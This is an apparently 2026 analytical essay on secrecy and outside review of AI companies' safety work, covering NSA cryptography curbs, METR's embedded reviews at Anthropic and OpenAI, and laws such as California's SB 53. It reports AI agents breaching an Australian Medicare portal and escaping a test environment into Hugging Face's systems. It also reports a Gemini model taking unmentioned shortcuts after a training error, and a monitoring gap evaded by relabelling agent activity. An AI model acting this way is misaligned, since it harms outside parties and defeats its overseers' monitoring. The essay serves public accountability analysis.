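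The history of fission research supports part of the comparison, because it shows that a sudden stop in publication can reveal that there is something to find. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Cook's readers could have drawn a similar conclusion from the missing papers on cryptography.

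A mathematical weakness is harder to keep secret than a war plan. Officers in Omaha chose SAC's aim points, so nobody in Moscow could have deduced them, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can rediscover a mathematical fact. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, used as a headline the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Withholding such a result can only delay others, whereas the government has kept most of the SIOP secret for more than sixty years.

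The law is also weaker, because no American law comparable to the Atomic Energy Act covers dangerous AI research in general. That act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials used it to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. They dropped the case after others published similar information. The Jerusalem Post reported that the NSA's proposals might not be formal requirements at all, and that the government had rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed.

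A voluntary arrangement is less strict than a law, but it lacks some of a law's protections. Someone who wants to see an old war plan can request a review and appeal a refusal, though the appeals panel works slowly. Nobody has a similar right to a company's unpublished results, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for releasing theirs. VandeHei also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

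The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it reads other countries' messages and could exploit a weakness that nobody else knows about. In this case it urged its own side to abandon the vulnerable methods, which suggests that it put defence first. If it had a permanent right to see every discovery first, it could choose each time whether to exploit the weakness or warn about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Giving the government that power would replace the unilateralist's curse with a single gatekeeper, which could also be wrong and would be harder to overrule.

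AI researchers often move between competing companies, whereas an officer who left Omaha could not join a competing nuclear command. California, where many of these researchers work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Researchers who leave are not allowed to take documents, but they can hardly forget that an attack exists or roughly how it works. This makes secrets harder to keep, but it may also help catch errors, because someone who has worked at two companies can recognise a mistake that staff at one of them have stopped noticing.

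AI companies also make money from what they know, whereas SAC wanted bombers and prestige but did not sell its war plan. An AI company that announces a discovery too dangerous to publish also advertises its models' power, and one that keeps a useful method to itself may gain an advantage over its rivals. The cryptography case gives some evidence of better motives, since Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government and began replacing their own systems. Anthropic's new rule is weaker evidence, because turning away fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions costs the company very little.

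## Outside review of confidential safety work at AI companies

The cryptography findings were unusual, but AI companies routinely keep private much of the work that would show whether their models are safe. They test models before announcing them, investigate their own accidents, and cut passages from the safety reports they publish. Their staff sign confidentiality agreements. In 2026 some companies began letting outsiders examine this work inside the companies, on terms each company negotiated with its reviewers.

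### Why safety work stays private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information, which are that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A description of a gap in the company's monitoring might help an attacker, while the size of a training run mostly interests competitors.

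Companies less often mention the risk to their reputations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that developers may fear what reviewers will find. For example, a reviewer might discover that a monitoring system the company had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). This fear has some legal basis, because an honest review can become evidence against the company that allowed it. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on the bank's data breach.

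Only someone who has seen the removed passage can tell which of these reasons explains a cut. In March 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checked five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found the labels mostly fair, although one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

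A later report shows that accurate wording can still leave out important information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not see how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider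 with only the public version would have struggled to raise that objection.

### The Medicare breach and Google's training error

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal had no warning that would have let them check what the agent had accessed and block its way in.

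There is no good security or commercial reason to keep such a breach from the victim, since a private warning to Canberra would not have helped an attacker or a competitor. Still, the delay does not prove that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, because a company can also notice a breach late. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic at first missed some incidents that arose during its own testing. Better monitoring would help companies discover breaches sooner, and a legal deadline would limit how long they could then wait to warn the victim.

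By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company was therefore willing to publish unflattering cases, though it did so slowly.

That same month Google published a mistake that nobody outside the company could have noticed. During a training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so the penalty made the model look better while making it harder to monitor. Charnock and colleagues had warned a month earlier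 that training errors could have this effect, and Google published a measurement of it that every other developer could use.

The contrast reflects the two companies' incentives more than their characters. Google's error harmed nobody outside the company, and it supported Google's existing practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's agent harmed an outside party, which could have legal and diplomatic consequences. Google also chose which error to publish, and outsiders cannot know whether it left out worse ones. Companies that disclose voluntarily will tend to publish instructive mistakes and leave out embarrassing ones, so somebody with independent access has to look for those.

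### Reviewers inside Anthropic

For years outside testers mostly sent questions to a nearly finished model over the internet, sometimes in a hurry. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* described METR's complaint that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with an earlier model. This kind of testing can show a model's abilities, but not whether the company's safeguards would catch it misbehaving on the company's computers.

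Outside reviewers got more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, which let it escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that such a flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The SIOP's duplicated weapons were similarly hard to notice without inside knowledge.

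In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with a team from METR. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes the arrangement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified.

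The first results were less open than those rules suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, since a faster competitor might also be less careful. METR published only three weeks after the announcement, so it may have done the work under different terms. If the new terms did apply, the categories are much broader in practice than they sound.

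METR could still state its main conclusions, explain where the cuts mattered, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Congress's auditors were in a weaker position when they described nuclear targeting, because the Pentagon had not shown them the plan.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge in September, but OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task:

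- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.
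- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and may request cuts to the report. Transluce wrote that this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

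The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. OpenAI presumably wants to protect its product plans, but this is a serious gap, because the agents that escape a company's controls are often models it has not released, and the public has no other way to learn about them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

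A different difficulty for Apollo is its rule on conversations with OpenAI employees, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against printing one engineer's mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether its employees' criticisms are published. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

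Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had the same complaint. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promises to the White House, which asked for less than Altman had pledged.

### Government testers and hired auditors

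Reviewers invited by a company know that it may not invite them back. Government testers, mainly the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, are more independent. Taxpayers fund them, and they can consult officials who know secrets about weapons. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of working with both, under their earlier names, as well as with METR and Apollo. But the government institutes have mostly tested models by agreement with the companies, so they see little of how a company runs its own agents.

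In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer published *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which reported that the American centre was about to get a new director. US officials have apparently become more forceful since then. VandeHei reported that they had rejected unreleased models without announcing it, which suggests that they can now force a change, though nobody outside can judge whether they stopped the right models.

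The White House has also asked companies to hire auditors. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The dates implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to apply.

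In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the question is a good one. Financial auditors work to published accounting standards and answer to a regulator. Anthropic plans to use the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

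| Arrangement | What reviewers may see | Who chooses and pays them | Who may cut or delay reports | Who must act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit | Anthropic may require cuts but cannot block publication | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI chose them; Transluce takes no payment | OpenAI may request cuts and delays | OpenAI; Transluce can appeal to the board committee |
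| Government institutes | Mainly models that companies provide | Governments | Institutes and companies, by agreement | Companies, unless the government steps in |
| White House accord auditors | Whatever each company agrees | Each company hires its own | Depends on the contract | The company |

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not to avoid embarrassment, and they must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. They must also send a state office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. The public has no right to see these summaries.

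The same law gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. The definition mainly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor direct effects, like the one in Australia, would probably not qualify. A company could therefore wait months to tell a foreign government about such a breach without violating California's law.

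Illinois goes further on outside review. Its SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act, as Charnock and colleagues report. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois auditor has a legal mandate that METR lacks, but checking whether a company followed its published policy is a narrower job than looking for dangers the policy missed.

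SB 53 also protects whistleblowers if they are employees responsible for handling critical safety risks. A developer may not silence or punish them if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection does not cover reports to journalists, and it seems not to cover embedded reviewers, who work for someone else.

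OpenAI's confidentiality agreements used to be much harsher. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, described an exit agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging the agreement violated it, so it was very nearly what Pozen calls a deep secret. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after Piper's report.

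OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now covers worries about AI safety as well as misconduct, and forbids retaliation. OpenAI also states that employees may report to government agencies, and it has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). Employees at other AI companies may have similar rights, but outsiders cannot compare policies that companies keep private.

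### Measured against the nuclear reviews

The nuclear reviews differed in their mandate from senior leaders, access to working files, technical skill, time, and power to force changes. The arrangements for outside review at AI companies are strongest in technical skill and weakest in power to force changes.

Amodei and Altman have given their reviewers a mandate from the top of each company. Kistiakowsky's mandate was stronger because it came from the president, who had authority over the organisation Kistiakowsky was inspecting. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants to METR. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Government institutes and Illinois auditors have mandates from outside the company. The White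 House auditors' mandate falls in between, since it rests on a public promise to the president with no legal penalty for breaking it.

METR at Anthropic comes closest to having full access to working files. OpenAI's assessors have selective access, and government testers usually have the model without the records around it. Reviewers with even partial access can find errors that no briefing would reveal. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also judged that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, though later evidence persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. METR was not embedded at Anthropic for this work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material it could use, some of it from an earlier review, including a report with its redacted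 passages restored, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR, Apollo and the other specialists have the technical skill, but people who understand these systems tend to know the people who build them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's independence is also questionable because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. A large audit firm would be more independent but know less about AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporarily barring reviewers from joining a company's competitors. This would protect the company's secrets, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at the company itself is a greater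 danger to the review.

The time outside reviewers get varies widely. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with roughly ten for Kistiakowsky's group in Omaha. METR's team at Anthropic has no announced end date, and Transluce has six weeks. The shortest recent review lasted six days, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reviewers could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More days would not fully solve the problem of volume, because companies' agents produce records faster than a small team can read them.

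None of the private reviewers can stop a model's training or release, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, cites court testimony in which the committee's head, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. The group doubts that the committee is independent enough, but the two requests show that it has used its power. Sending the committee Transluce's unredacted findings therefore gives them to people who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues propose adding a named senior employee responsible for the company's response, a published plan for dealing with each recommendation, and eventually a government body for serious problems that the company leaves unresolved.

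Companies have reasons for not going that far. Reviewers can accidentally leak secrets, and METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that volunteers for inspection also takes on legal and reputational risks that its less careful competitors avoid. A law that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

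Until then, reviewers depend mostly on being able to publish, which Admiral Burke could not do with his objections to the SIOP. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about an early warning threshold within three months of the company's report. Anthropic did not have to change anything, but it could no longer leave the question to its own staff.
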